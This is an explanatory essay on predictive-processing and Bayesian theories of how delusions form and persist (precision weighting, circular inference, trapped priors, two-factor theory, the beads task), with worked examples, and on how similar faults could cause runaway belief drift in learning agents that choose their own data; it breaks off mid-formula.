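# What theories of human delusion suggest about runaway belief drift in learning agents

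## Beliefs, precision and agents that choose their own data

A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. Delusions occur in schizophrenia, dementia and several other disorders, and the most common kind is paranoid, in which the person believes that others mean them harm. Predictive processing, an influential group of theories in neuroscience, holds that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and corrects itself when a prediction fails. On these theories, a delusion comes from a fault in how the brain weighs its expectations against the evidence, and the person's own actions can then add support for the belief. Artificial learning agents, programs that form estimates of their surroundings and act on them, must also weigh expectations against evidence. Many of them also choose, label or write the data they learn from, so a similar fault might occur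 in them and cause a belief to drift further and further from the truth.

### Why resistance to evidence is the puzzle

The definition above follows the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the standard American handbook of psychiatric diagnosis. Its fifth edition describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", which does not require them to be false, but the glossary keeps an older definition that begins "a false belief". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) compares the two and gives reasons to prefer the newer one. For example, a man's belief that his wife is unfaithful can be a delusion even if it is true.

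Parsapoor and Sayyah (2026), in *When Delusion Becomes Reality*, describe a woman whom psychiatrists treated for six years for delusional jealousy. Three antipsychotic drugs, taken in turn, had not helped, and she had just begun electroconvulsive therapy when her husband confessed to a long affair and a secret second marriage. By the dates they give, she had held her conviction for about ten years by then, and he admitted to an affair of more than five. They read the case partly as a misdiagnosis and partly as a possible delusion that happened to be true, because she had based her certainty on small changes in his routine and spending. One case cannot settle the definition of delusion, but this one shows that whether a belief is true is a separate question from how a person holds it.

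Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* that mistaken beliefs are ordinary, since everyone judges by rough heuristics and mentally healthy people hold paranoid ideas too. It is harder to explain why someone keeps such a belief for years despite open contradiction. They found 74 published accounts of how delusions persist, but only two were mainly about persistence. A recurring explanation is avoidance. For example, a man who thinks his neighbours are dangerous stays indoors and never finds out that they are harmless. Lincoln and colleagues object that avoidance cannot fully explain persistence, since some patients do not withdraw and keep the belief even though they go on meeting evidence against it. A theory therefore has to explain why people miss contrary evidence and why they change their beliefs too little when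 they do meet it.

### The update rule

How much a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on its weight, which a short formula gives in the simplest case. A Bayesian reasoner needs a prior, which is what it believes before seeing the evidence, and a likelihood, which is how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, which is what the reasoner believes afterwards.

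Suppose the belief concerns a quantity, such as a temperature, and all the uncertainty has the shape of a bell curve. The prediction error is the difference between what the reasoner expected and what it observed. Precision is the inverse of variance, so a narrow curve has high precision and a wide one has low. The new estimate is then

new mean = old mean + [evidence precision / (evidence precision + prior precision)] × prediction error

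*The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this rule to explain what could go wrong in psychosis. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues, 2014) sets out a model of learning in changing surroundings, and the rule has the same form at the lowest level of that model.

If a prior has mean 0 and precision 4, an observation of 10 gives a prediction error of 10. If the observation has precision 1, its weight is 1/5 and the new mean is 2. If it has precision 16, its weight is 16/20 and the new mean is 8. Scaling the prediction error this way is called precision weighting.

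An agent can therefore reach a badly wrong estimate without making an arithmetic error. If a thermometer has precision 16 but the agent assigns it 1, its estimate will be 2 when it should be 8. The estimate would also be 2 if the agent rated the thermometer correctly but gave its prior a precision of 64 instead of 4. The two precisions affect the mean only through their ratio, so someone who sees only the estimate cannot tell whether the agent overrated its prior or underrated the observation.

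Beliefs also become harder to change when the agent updates them correctly, because each observation adds its precision to the belief's. After that first reading of precision 1, the agent's estimate has a precision of 5, so a second reading of 10 with the same precision gets a weight of only 1/6 and moves the estimate from 2 to about 3.3. This is correct in a stable world. In a changing one, old evidence becomes less relevant, so the agent has to account for volatility, which is how often it expects the rules of its environment to change. Mathys and colleagues increase the prior's variance before each observation, and increase it more when the agent expects more change. If the variance went from 0.2 to 0.5, the precision would fall from 5 to 2, and the second reading would get a weight of 1/3.

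So far we have treated observations as given, but an agent's actions change what it observes next. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) reviews active inference, a theory in which perception, learning and action all serve to reduce the mismatch between a model and its observations. Someone who expects to be warm and finds the room cold can revise the expectation or light the fire, and either removes the prediction error. Lighting the fire is harmless, but acting to make observations fit beliefs about the world can lead to self-confirming sampling, in which an agent chooses what to observe so that it seldom meets evidence against its current belief. The man who stays indoors is doing this. Self-confirming sampling is a property of the agent's policy, the rule or plan by which it selects actions, and may occur even when its update rule is sound.

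### What chosen evidence can and cannot do

It is tempting to conclude that self-confirming sampling alone will carry an agent off into false certainty. For a correct Bayesian it will not, because of the martingale property: a well-calibrated Bayesian's average posterior equals the prior. (Calibrated means that of all the things the agent believes with probability 0.7, about 70% are true.)

Suppose an agent gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and runs a test that comes out positive 80% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The agent should expect a positive result with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. A positive result would raise its belief to 0.56/0.65, or about 0.86, and a negative one would lower it to 0.14/0.35, or 0.40. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities of 65% and 35%, is 0.7, the same as the agent's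 initial belief.

In *Posterior Probabilities*, Hart and Rinott (2022) write the property as an equation in which the expected next posterior, given everything observed so far, equals the current one. If an agent could foresee being more confident tomorrow, it would already have grounds to be more confident today. As *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains, the previous update should have accounted for any predictable change. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used this rule to build a measure of entrenched reasoning in language models.

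The equality holds for every test the agent might run, whatever the error rates, so it also holds for any policy that chooses tests based on what the agent already knows. Suppose the agent swaps its sharp test for a soft one, which comes out positive 99% of the time if the belief is true and 90% of the time if it is false. The agent will now get the answer it expects about 96% of the time. But each positive result raises its belief only from 0.70 to 0.72, while the rare negative lowers it to 0.19, so the average is still 0.7. A correct Bayesian therefore gains no confidence on average, even if it always picks the softest tests available.

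Biased choice can leave an error uncorrected. Suppose a diner wrongly believes that a new restaurant is worse than the usual one. The diner never goes, so the belief never changes. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) notes that economists have long known of such cases, in which an agent may do best to keep a wrong belief because experimenting is not worthwhile. But for the belief to drift in a predictable direction, the agent must have a further fault.

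One such fault is failing to account for how the evidence was produced. Suppose the hypothesis is false and the agent runs the soft test ten times, with independent results. It will typically see nine positives and one negative. An agent that interprets these results correctly lowers its probability for the hypothesis from 0.7 to about 0.35. An agent that treats them as results of the sharp test raises it to above 0.999. Both agents have the same data and policy, and differ only in that the second uses the wrong likelihoods.

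Another fault is a misspecified model, which leaves the truth out of the possibilities the agent considers. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* shows that such an agent's beliefs can stay wrong even if it never stops experimenting. The usual guarantee that a Bayesian's beliefs converge holds under the agent's own prior, so it does not ensure convergence on the truth when that prior gives the truth zero probability.

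### Runaway drift and its milder relatives

In runaway belief drift, beliefs move away from the truth and each step makes the next more likely. This happens to the agent that misreads soft tests if it also picks softer tests as it grows more confident. A softer test is more likely to give a positive result, and when the agent misreads that result, it grows more confident and picks an even softer test.

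Belief in something false can also rise for a while when nothing is wrong with the agent or its data. Hart and Rinott show that when there are only two hypotheses, each new observation lowers belief in the false one on average, but that this need not hold with three or more. Suppose an agent is watching tosses of one of three coins, which land heads 70%, 60% and 10% of the time, and initially gives each a one-in-three chance of being the coin in play. The true coin is the 60% one. After a single toss, the agent's belief in the 70% coin rises on average from 0.333 to 0.375, while its belief in the 10% coin falls. Only someone who knows which coin is in play can predict this rise, so the agent's beliefs still satisfy the martingale property. With enough tosses, its belief in the 70% coin falls towards zero. A few steps in the wrong direction are therefore not evidence of anything worse than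 ordinary error.

A lot of movement in belief doesn't prove a fault either. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) sets out the result that, for a Bayesian, the expected movement of belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example of the sharp test, the average squared change in belief and the average fall in variance are both about 0.048. Movement is suspicious when it regularly exceeds the fall in uncertainty.

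Some belief drift reinforces itself but still settles. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) describes the loop in which the agent's behaviour affects the feedback it gets, the agent interprets that feedback through a wrong model, and the new belief changes its behaviour. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) summarises a well-known example, a 2018 model by the economists Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack. The agent in that model overrates its ability, and learning about its circumstances from its results leads it away from the best action.

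In a made-up example, a manager's output is her ability plus the state of the market, minus half a point for every point by which her plan misjudges the market. Her ability is 5, but she is certain that it is 6. The market is at 10, and her plan correctly assumes 10, so output is 15 when she expected 16. Since she does not doubt her ability, she blames the market and lowers her estimate of it to 9.3, which fits the result. She changes the plan to match, which makes it wrong, and output falls to 14.7. The estimate that fits is now 8.9, then 8.6, with each step two thirds the size of the one before, and it converges on 8. At that point her output is 14, exactly what she expects, so nothing in her experience will ever correct her.

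If the penalty for a wrong plan rises from half a point to a whole point, the steps stop shrinking and the estimate falls by half a point every round, without end. Whether a loop settles depends on how strongly each error feeds the next, and with noisy data the first few rounds of the two cases would look much alike. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies a third possibility, in which agents' beliefs never converge because belief, action and evidence keep disturbing one another. It treats the overconfident learner as a related case, a spiral of "misdirected learning".

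### Four ways of choosing data

An agent can choose its data in part by where it acts, since it gets observations only from the places it goes. The diner and the man indoors both choose their data this way, as does a gambler who plays only one of two slot machines.

An agent can also choose its data through what it looks up. A program with a search engine chooses which query to type and which result to open, and a mistaken first guess can shape both choices. He et al. remark that as language models act more independently, what they seek next depends on how they interpret their situation.

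A third way is to decide which answers to treat as correct. Training often needs an answer key, and where none exists, developers can use a majority-vote reward, which rewards answers that match the model's most common answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60 times in 100, training rewards that answer, and the correct answer, given 25 times, counts as a mistake.

Lastly, an agent may read what it wrote earlier. A language model's earlier sentences become part of the input for its later ones, and an agent's notes become its memory. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model that conditions on its own previous answers, which it takes to mean that the model's belief should not shift systematically as the answers accumulate. For example, if an urn starts with seven red balls and three black, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the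 same colour, the expected share of red stays at 70% after any number of draws. The share in any single urn will still wander before settling at a value of its own. Similarly, a model's belief may vary from run to run, but if it shifted in one direction on average, the model would be treating its own output as new evidence.

These ways differ in how they expose an agent to counter-evidence, meaning an observation that favours a rival belief. When an agent acts or looks something up, the result comes from the world and could always count against the belief. When it grades its own answers or rereads its own notes, it may get no new observation of the world, and then any correction has to come from outside the loop.

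## Theories of how delusions form and persist

Predictive processing theories began as explanations of why a person starts to believe something strange. They do not explain as easily why the belief persists, and most later versions are attempts to explain this while keeping the original account.

### The standard account and its difficulty

In what Sterzer and colleagues call the canonical account of psychosis, the brain gives its prior beliefs too little precision, its sensory evidence too much, or both. Prediction errors then carry too much weight. Events that other people would ignore, such as a stranger's cough or a familiar number plate, seem surprising and in need of explanation. Psychiatrists call this early state delusional mood. The person forms the delusion while trying to make sense of this experience.

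On this account, NMDA receptors, which respond to the chemical messenger glutamate, may also be underactive and so weaken the priors, while excess dopamine activity may give too much weight to the evidence. Ketamine, which blocks NMDA receptors, can briefly give healthy people delusion-like ideas, and researchers use it as a model of early psychosis. Visual illusions provide some further support. Most people who look into a hollow mask see an ordinary face bulging towards them, because they have a strong prior that faces bulge outwards. People with schizophrenia are less prone to this illusion. Haarsma, Kok and Browning (2022), in *The promise of layer-specific neuroimaging for testing predictive coding theories of psychosis*, point out that giving too much weight to what the eyes see would explain this just as well as a weak prior.

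If the errors come from a fault inside the brain, no ordinary explanation will make them stop. *When people hold weird beliefs and can't give them up* (Kaltenboeck, 2016) quotes an analogy by the neuroscientists Chris Frith and Karl Friston about a car whose warning light is too sensitive. The light stays on, so the driver takes the car to a garage, which finds nothing wrong. Since the light is still on, the driver decides the garage is incompetent and reports it to a consumer guide. The guide clears the garage, and the driver concludes that the guide is corrupt.

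But the driver in this story trusts the light and dismisses the mechanics, whereas someone who overweights evidence in general should also give too much weight to what the mechanics say. An agent with this fault should drop odd beliefs as easily as it picks them up, as the update rule shows. In the earlier example, an observation of 10 with precision 1 should move a prior of mean 0 and precision 4 only to 2. If the agent swaps the two precisions, it gives the observation a weight of 4/5 and its estimate jumps to 8, which looks like the sudden adoption of a strange belief. But if it keeps giving new evidence a weight of 4/5, a single observation of 0 brings the estimate back to 1.6.

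Corlett, Honey and Fletcher (2016) concede in *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* that their early version of the theory explained why beliefs change too readily, and so could not explain why delusions are so tenacious.

### Weak priors below, strong priors above

One answer from Sterzer and colleagues is that priors may be too weak at the low levels of the brain's model, which predict immediate features of a scene such as edges and sounds, and too strong at the high levels, which hold abstract beliefs such as what other people intend. When perception is unreliable, the brain may compensate by relying more on its abstract beliefs, which then shape perception to fit them. Someone who believes that the neighbours are hostile sees hostility in an ambiguous glance and takes the glance as further evidence.

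Haarsma and colleagues describe 2013 simulations by Rick Adams and others in which a rise in the precision of priors offsets prediction errors that are too precise, but also makes the agent lose touch with its surroundings. For example, suppose a belief has precision 4 and a friend's reassurance also deserves precision 4, so the reassurance should get a weight of 1/2. If the brain has raised the belief's precision to 16 to withstand many false alarms, the reassurance gets a weight of only 1/5, even though it is just as reliable.

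A related answer is that delusions develop in two phases. While a delusion is forming, the person's model of the world is uncertain and almost anything can change it. In a later consolidation phase, the new belief has a strong influence of its own. This fits clinicians' observations that delusions are often still malleable in early psychosis and fixed in chronic patients. But describing the two phases doesn't explain what causes the shift from one to the other.

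Corlett and colleagues suggest that the brain does this by learning to learn less from its errors. It may track how well it can predict its surroundings in general, as well as how wrong each prediction was. If errors stay large whatever it predicts, it makes sense to treat them as noise and change less in response to each one. A brain that generates its own false errors would make the same adjustment, so whatever the person believed by then would persist. Corlett and colleagues call this speculative, but it explains the fixed belief as a result of the original fault, whereas the account of strong high-level priors needs an extra assumption about which levels fail in which direction.

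Lincoln and colleagues expand on that last point in their 2026 review, asking why the weighting should go wrong at some levels and not others, or even in opposite directions, and why this does not produce a much wider range of distorted beliefs. They also discuss Capgras delusion, in which a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Some patients briefly realise that this is false. If high-level beliefs control perception as strongly as the theory requires, that insight should change how the supposed impostor seems to them and so make the recovery last, but it does not.

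### The delusion as protection

According to Lincoln and colleagues, Sarah Fineberg and Philip Corlett propose that a delusion persists because it benefits the person by protecting their other beliefs. While false prediction errors continue, every belief is open to revision and uncertainty keeps growing. The delusion stops this from getting worse by giving a single explanation for all the strange experiences.

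*Are clinical delusions adaptive?* discusses Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett's comparison of delusions to a shear pin, a metal pin in a boat's engine that breaks when the propeller hits a log, protecting the rest of the machinery. A delusion might similarly be a limited failure that prevents a larger one. *The Ethics of Delusional Belief* sets out a more detailed account of the benefit by Aaron Mishara and Corlett. They argue that once the delusion provides an explanation, the person's anxiety ends and their attention is no longer stuck on puzzling details. Habitual learning resumes, and the person can respond to their surroundings again.

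A belief's benefit does not by itself make the belief resistant to evidence, so supporters of the protective account borrow a mechanism from memory research. Recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable, and the brain then stores it again in a process called reconsolidation. *Delusions and prediction error* describes an experiment on crabs that had learned to expect something frightening. The crabs learned that the danger had passed when the experimenters clearly contradicted this expectation, but a reminder without contradiction strengthened the fear memory.

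Corlett and colleagues found something similar in people. They taught volunteers to associate a cue with a pleasant or unpleasant outcome, and a day later presented the cue alone while the volunteers were on either ketamine or a placebo. The memories became stronger under ketamine than under placebo, and the effect was larger in people who had more psychosis-like symptoms on the drug. On this theory, each false prediction error brings the delusion to mind without contradicting it, so the belief grows stronger with no new evidence in its favour. Arguing with the person may have the same effect, because it also reminds them of the delusion.

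This is one of the few proposals whose mechanism has experimental support, although the memories were simple associations and the volunteers were not deluded. Lincoln and colleagues write that it is still unclear under what conditions a reminder strengthens a memory, and that some researchers suggest reconsolidation can help extinguish fear. They also note that delusions bring distress, isolation and loss of work, which is a lot to suffer for relief from uncertainty. One reply is that nobody can foresee these harms when the delusion begins.

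### First guesses that learn from their own results

Harding, Wolpe and colleagues (2024), in *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*, object that none of these additions accounts for how suddenly some delusions arise. Patients describe a moment of revelation in which they stop searching for explanations and become completely certain. A process of small corrections should not produce such an abrupt change. Harding and colleagues also worry that a theory that needs a new addition for each fact it can't explain may be able to fit any evidence.

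Their alternative uses hybrid predictive coding, a general model of perception that combines two kinds of inference. The slow kind, iterative inference, starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step to reduce prediction error. The fast kind, amortised inference, is a learned shortcut from an input to a belief, based on the beliefs the slow process reached in similar situations. Normally the shortcut supplies a first guess, the slow process refines it, and the difference between the guess and the refined belief is used to train the shortcut.

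Harding and colleagues see two ways this can go wrong. In the first, the brain applies a shortcut in the wrong setting. In a horror film, the viewer knows without thinking that a bread knife in an open drawer means something terrible is about to happen. If the same shortcut operates in a friend's kitchen, the slow process should correct it, but may fail to if the person's prior that kitchen knives are harmless has weakened. A shortcut can produce an abstract belief about as quickly as it can recognise an object, so the sinister meaning arrives as fast as the sight of the knife and feels just as much like a fact.

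The second way can occur even when the slow process works properly. Because that process reduces error step by step, it can stop at an explanation that no small change improves, even though a very different explanation would fit better. Suppose a colleague smiles after you make a mistake in a presentation. "She is gloating" accounts for the smile about as well as "she is being friendly", and a person who settles on the first may find no small revision that improves it. The shortcut then learns from this result as it would from a correct one, so next time the first guess starts closer to gloating.

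A made-up scale from 0 ("friendly") to 10 ("gloating") shows how this can entrench itself. A ridge at 6 separates the two, so a first guess above 6 slides to 10 and a guess below it slides to 0. The first guess is 7, so the slow process ends at 10. If the shortcut then moves halfway towards that result each time, later first guesses are 8.5, 9.25 and about 9.6. The colleague then starts to behave more warmly, which moves the ridge to 8. The original guess of 7 would now lead to "friendly", but the first guess has risen to 9.6 and still leads to "gloating". Each wrong answer has made the next one more likely and harder to correct, even though the slow process worked correctly every time.

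This proposal comes closer than the standard account to explaining why delusions form suddenly and then resist change, because the shortcut is learned from the agent's own conclusions, whether or not they are true. However, Harding and colleagues describe the proposal as preliminary and conceptual, and they present no simulation of it. They suggest testing its prediction that disrupting feedback from higher brain areas should impair people less in situations for which they have already learned a shortcut than in new ones.

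### Counting the same evidence more than once

Circular inference, a theory developed by Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève, places the fault in how the levels of the brain exchange messages. Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, define it as the corruption of sensory data by prior information and of prior information by sensory data. A lower level passes evidence up, a higher level forms an expectation from it, and the expectation comes back down. If the lower level then sends that expectation back up as if it were independent evidence, the brain counts the same evidence twice. Inhibitory signals normally prevent this by cancelling the repeated message. According to the theory, inhibition is too weak relative to excitation in schizophrenia, so messages keep circulating between levels.

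Suppose a sound is 1.5 times as likely if someone is outside the door as if nobody is, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A person who began at even odds should now be 60% sure that someone is there. If they count the same sound four times, the ratio becomes 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, and they become about 84% sure. Counting it ten times would make them 98% sure. Weak evidence can therefore produce near-certainty even when the person judges the sound itself correctly. The standard account can explain such near-certainty only by assuming that the person overestimates the sound's precision.

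The example describes an ascending loop, in which evidence echoes upwards and people come to expect what they see. In a descending loop, a prior is mistaken for evidence, so people see what they expect. When Jardri and colleagues tested patients, ascending loops tracked the severity of symptoms such as delusions, although descending loops look better suited to explaining why delusions persist. *Circular inference in bistable perception* reports some circularity in healthy people too, so any difference between them and patients is one of degree.

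Descending loops also help explain what some writers call trapped priors, beliefs that can become so strong that every experience seems to confirm them. For example, a person with a severe fear of dogs might spend an hour with a calm dog and come out more afraid, because the fear shaped how they experienced the whole encounter.

As stated, this cannot be true of a correct Bayesian, because a strong prior shrinks the effect of evidence but never reverses its direction. Suppose someone is 99% sure that dogs are dangerous, and that calm behaviour is three times as likely from a harmless dog as from a dangerous one. Seeing one calm dog lowers the odds from 99 to 1 to 33 to 1, or about 97%. After five calm dogs, the belief is below 30%. Only a prior of exactly zero on the truth can never change, which *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* treats as the extreme limit of stubbornness.

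A trap therefore needs a further fault, and counting the prior twice is enough. Suppose the person starts at odds of 4 to 1 (80%) that the dog is dangerous. The dog's calm behaviour should divide the odds by 3, reducing them to 4/3 (57%). But if the prior also enters as evidence, the odds become 4 × 4 / 3, or about 5.3 to 1 (84%). A growling dog would also have raised the belief, so an onlooker could predict the rise in advance, which the martingale property rules out for a sound reasoner. In this example, the tipping point is at odds of 3 to 1. If the person starts below it, repeated encounters with calm dogs remove the fear, but above it each encounter makes the fear worse. More convincing evidence would raise the tipping point, so whether the prior is trapped depends on the evidence the person is likely to meet.

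Memory could produce a similar trap. If a person is 97% sure that a calm dog is dangerous but stores only the verdict "dangerous", they will remember it as one more dangerous dog.

### Beliefs that reinterpret the evidence

A belief can also survive contrary evidence even when the reasoner makes no error in calculation. A prediction usually depends on both a central belief and supporting assumptions, which philosophers of science call auxiliary hypotheses, so when it fails, the reasoner must decide which to blame. *When Rituals Fail* summarises an argument by the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman that it can be rational to blame an auxiliary hypothesis and keep the central belief, if the central belief had a much higher prior probability. In its example, a rainmaking ritual brings no rain, and the community blames someone who has broken a taboo.

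Suppose a villager is 90% sure that the ritual works and thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has broken a taboo. A working ritual always brings rain unless someone has broken a taboo, in which case it never rains. If the ritual does nothing, the chance of a dry day is 80%. After a dry day, Bayes' rule lowers the villager's belief in the ritual only from 90% to 77%, and raises the belief that someone has broken a taboo from 30% to 84%. If the villager had started at 50% for the ritual and 5% for a broken taboo, the same dry day would have lowered belief in the ritual to 6%.

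If the culprit is still in the village, a second failure raises belief in the ritual from 77% to 81%, because the amended theory now predicts dry weather with certainty, while the theory that rituals do nothing predicts it with only 80% probability. So repeated failure can strengthen a belief even in someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly, provided that the belief already accounts for such failures. But rain would now refute the amended theory. A believer who responded to rain by deciding that the culprit must have just left would avoid that refutation, but would no longer be following Bayes' rule.

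Delusions can also stretch to fit contrary evidence. Corlett and colleagues imagine a man with Capgras delusion whose relatives greet his wife warmly, which he explains by saying that they are in on the plot. If he believes that conspirators would act just as an innocent family would, their behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives him no evidence either way. Sterzer and colleagues add that someone whose predictions about others keep failing may come to see people as unreliable in general, so that attempts to talk that person out of the delusion have little effect.

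Kaltenboeck extends this into an account of "hijacking beliefs", which can take hold in a brain that works normally. For example, a child learns of a supernatural being from its parents, has every reason to trust them, and so adopts the belief with high precision. An invisible being with extraordinary powers is compatible with nearly any experience, so the belief produces few prediction errors. The belief may also come with instructions about whom to trust, such as a warning that doubters are deceivers. It then affects perception. In an experiment that Kaltenboeck cites, researchers played white noise to volunteers and told them that it might contain a faint recording of "White Christmas". Almost a third reported hearing the song, although it was never played. Finally, the belief affects what believers do. They spend time with each other and read approved books, so they encounter less that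 could change their minds.

Kaltenboeck calls the account speculative, but it does cover the many people who hold strange, rigid beliefs without signs of illness. Its starting point fits delusions less well, because most people with delusions did not learn them from a trusted community. The later steps do not depend on where the belief came from, so they could protect a delusion just as well.

### Two faults, and the origin of the idea

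The main rival to these theories came from studying brain damage. Max Coltheart, a cognitive neuropsychologist, and his colleagues argue that a delusion requires two separate faults. In Capgras delusion, the first is a loss of the bodily arousal that normally accompanies the sight of a familiar face. The patient's wife looks right but does not feel familiar, which suggests that she is an impostor. The second fault, which Coltheart links to damage in the right frontal lobe, is a failure to reject that idea despite evidence against it.

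Two-factor theory proposes a second fault because the first is not enough to cause a delusion. Parrott (2019) notes in *Delusional Predictions and Explanations* that some people with damage to another part of the frontal lobe also lack this arousal but do not become deluded. The theory also offers a direct explanation of why delusions persist, since the second fault is an inability to revise beliefs. But people with delusions can often learn about other things perfectly well, so this inability would have to be selective.

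Corlett and colleagues reply that the theories disagree less than they seem to. They argue that perception and belief are both inferences, so faulty prediction errors low in the hierarchy could produce the odd experience, and faulty errors higher up could prevent the person from rejecting the odd explanation. Parrott thinks predictive processing can also explain why some people without arousal do not develop the delusion, since those who become deluded may be the only ones who overestimate the precision of the resulting error. These cases therefore cannot show which theory is right.

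Parrott's own objection applies to both. Suppose a man who always holidays in Spain goes to Greece this year because Spain has become too expensive. The price explains why he did not go to Spain, but not why he chose Greece over Italy or staying at home. Precision has the same limitation. A very strong prediction error could explain why a woman stops believing that the person in front of her is her mother, but not why she concludes that the person is an impostor. She could instead have supposed that her mother had changed her appearance or that something was wrong with her own brain, or she could have suspended judgement.

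Theorists often obscure this gap by simply assigning the delusional hypothesis a prior probability. Ryan McKay's Bayesian model of Capgras delusion gives the impostor hypothesis a prior of 0.00027, so the evidence would have to favour an impostor by about 3,700 to 1 just to reach even odds. McKay also adds a bias towards explanations that fit the data well. But Parrott asks why the hypothesis has any probability at all. People do not consider every conceivable explanation of an event, because there are far too many, and most people would not consider an impostor who looks exactly like their mother.

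Parrott considers three ways in which the list itself could go wrong. A filter that normally removes absurd ideas might fail and let too many through. The person might stop generating ideas too early, which gives each idea on the short list a larger share of the probability. Or an overwhelming prediction error might wipe out the whole list, so that the next idea has no competition. Parrott admits that these explain only why an absurd idea stays on the list, not why the person thought of it in the first place. This objection is weaker for jealousy, where the suspicion is ordinary, and it largely doesn't apply to theories of persistence, which start from a belief the person already has.

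### Opposite faults, same delusion

Another worry is that precision can explain too much. Parrott contrasts two philosophers who use it in opposite ways. Andy Clark suggests that delusions arise when the brain gives its prediction errors too much weight and has to form increasingly strange explanations for them. Jakob Hohwy suggests that the brain may give them too little weight, because it expects its senses to be noisy, and so drift into a private view of the world that experience no longer corrects. Parrott regards this flexibility as a strength, since different delusions may have different causes.

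Haarsma and colleagues are less comfortable with this flexibility. Priors could seem too weak because they are weak or because sensory signals are too strong, and they could seem too strong because they are strong or because sensory signals are too weak. Each of these four changes could occur at any level, so the theory can explain the same behaviour in several ways. They hope that brain scans fine enough to separate the layers of the cortex will help to distinguish these explanations, since signals from higher areas and from the senses arrive mainly in different layers. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* goes further and argues that a theory is no longer science if researchers can always adjust its priors or move to another level. It says they must fix the priors, the level and the form of inference before they collect any data.

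The criticism applies more to some theories than to others. Circular inference and hybrid predictive coding at least specify a process by which a belief gains strength, and an experimenter can try to interrupt that process. Attributing a delusion to "strong high-level priors" without more detail comes close to restating that the belief is hard to change.

### Relief, avoidance and what the models leave out

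Lincoln and colleagues reviewed 74 accounts of delusions: 25 cognitive-behavioural, 18 Bayesian, 11 neurobiological, 8 motivational, 6 from associative learning and 6 from social psychology. Two were mainly about why delusions persist. One was the theory of memory reconsolidation, and the other held that a delusion satisfies psychological needs, such as the need for a sense of direction and coherence. The rest were mainly about how delusions begin, with some remarks on why they persist.

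Those remarks agree more than their different vocabulary suggests. Lincoln and colleagues report that most of the models give a role to avoidance and to operant learning, in which an action becomes more frequent because it brings a reward or ends something unpleasant. Believing in a plot may relieve confusion, and staying indoors reduces fear. In each case, the relief reinforces the belief or behaviour that produced it. This explanation works best for paranoid beliefs. A person who believes they have a great mission may have no fear to escape, so it is less clear what they would be avoiding.

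Some of the models also describe how acting on a belief can create evidence for it. A man who thinks others want to control him resists them, they lose patience, and some reject him. He is then correct to observe that people are hostile, but to interpret their hostility properly he would need to recognise his own part in causing it.

The evidence for these ideas is still mostly correlational. In studies of healthy volunteers, avoidance and other defensive behaviour were among the strongest predictors of paranoia, and treatments that reduce such behaviour have had promising results. But Lincoln and colleagues found little research that directly tests whether avoidance makes a threat belief grow, or whether adopting a delusional explanation brings any short-term benefit. They know of no study showing that reducing the proposed reasoning deficits strongly affects how long a delusion lasts. They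 also conclude that none of the 74 models satisfactorily explains, step by step, what happens in a person's mind when they encounter evidence against their delusion.

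## Laboratory tests with beads and card decks

Researchers can rarely watch a patient encounter evidence against a delusion for the first time, and even when they can, they don't know exactly how much it should change the patient's belief. So they mostly test predictive processing theories with simple games, in which players work out which jar a bead came from or which deck of cards pays best. Because the experimenter sets the odds, researchers can calculate what a player should believe at each step and compare it with what the player says or does.

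### Beads from a hidden jar

Lincoln and colleagues credit the psychologists David Hemsley and Philippa Garety with proposing that delusions come from departures from Bayes' rule. According to *A Proposed Probabilistic Method for Distinguishing Between Delusions and Other Environmental Judgements*, early work by Hemsley, Garety and others inspired Huq and colleagues to give the beads task to 15 patients with active delusions, 15 patients with disorders other than schizophrenia and 15 controls.

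*Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis* describes the usual procedure for the bead test. One jar holds 85 black beads and 15 red, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter chooses a jar out of sight and shows beads from it one at a time, and the participant says when they are certain which jar it is. Someone who decides after one or two beads is "jumping to conclusions". As a group, people with delusions have repeatedly needed fewer beads to decide than other people.

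It is less clear that deciding after one or two beads is a mistake. One black bead makes the mainly black jar 85% likely, and a second makes it 97% likely, so a person who stops there has good grounds. The number of beads someone asks for depends on how they weigh the evidence, how sure they want to be, and how much they want the session to end.

Haste also does not increase steadily with odd beliefs. *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions* compared patients with two groups who were not ill, one prone to delusion-like ideas and one not. Patients jumped to conclusions most often. The other two groups needed about the same number of beads as each other, and the delusion-prone group jumped to conclusions less often than the group that was not prone. If haste led to delusions, the delusion-prone group should have done so more often.

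Asking participants to estimate the probability of each jar is more informative. *Bayesian reasoning with emotional material in patients with schizophrenia* reported such estimates from 30 patients who had delusions and 32 controls. The patients' estimates were further from the correct ones, especially when the jars were hard to tell apart (60:40), and the gap was larger in patients with more delusional symptoms. But an estimate can be wrong because the person gives too much weight either to the latest bead or to what they already believed.

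Baker, Konova and colleagues separated these two errors in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia* (2019). Their model has one weight for the old belief and another for the new bead:

new log-odds = w1 × old log-odds + w2 × log-likelihood ratio

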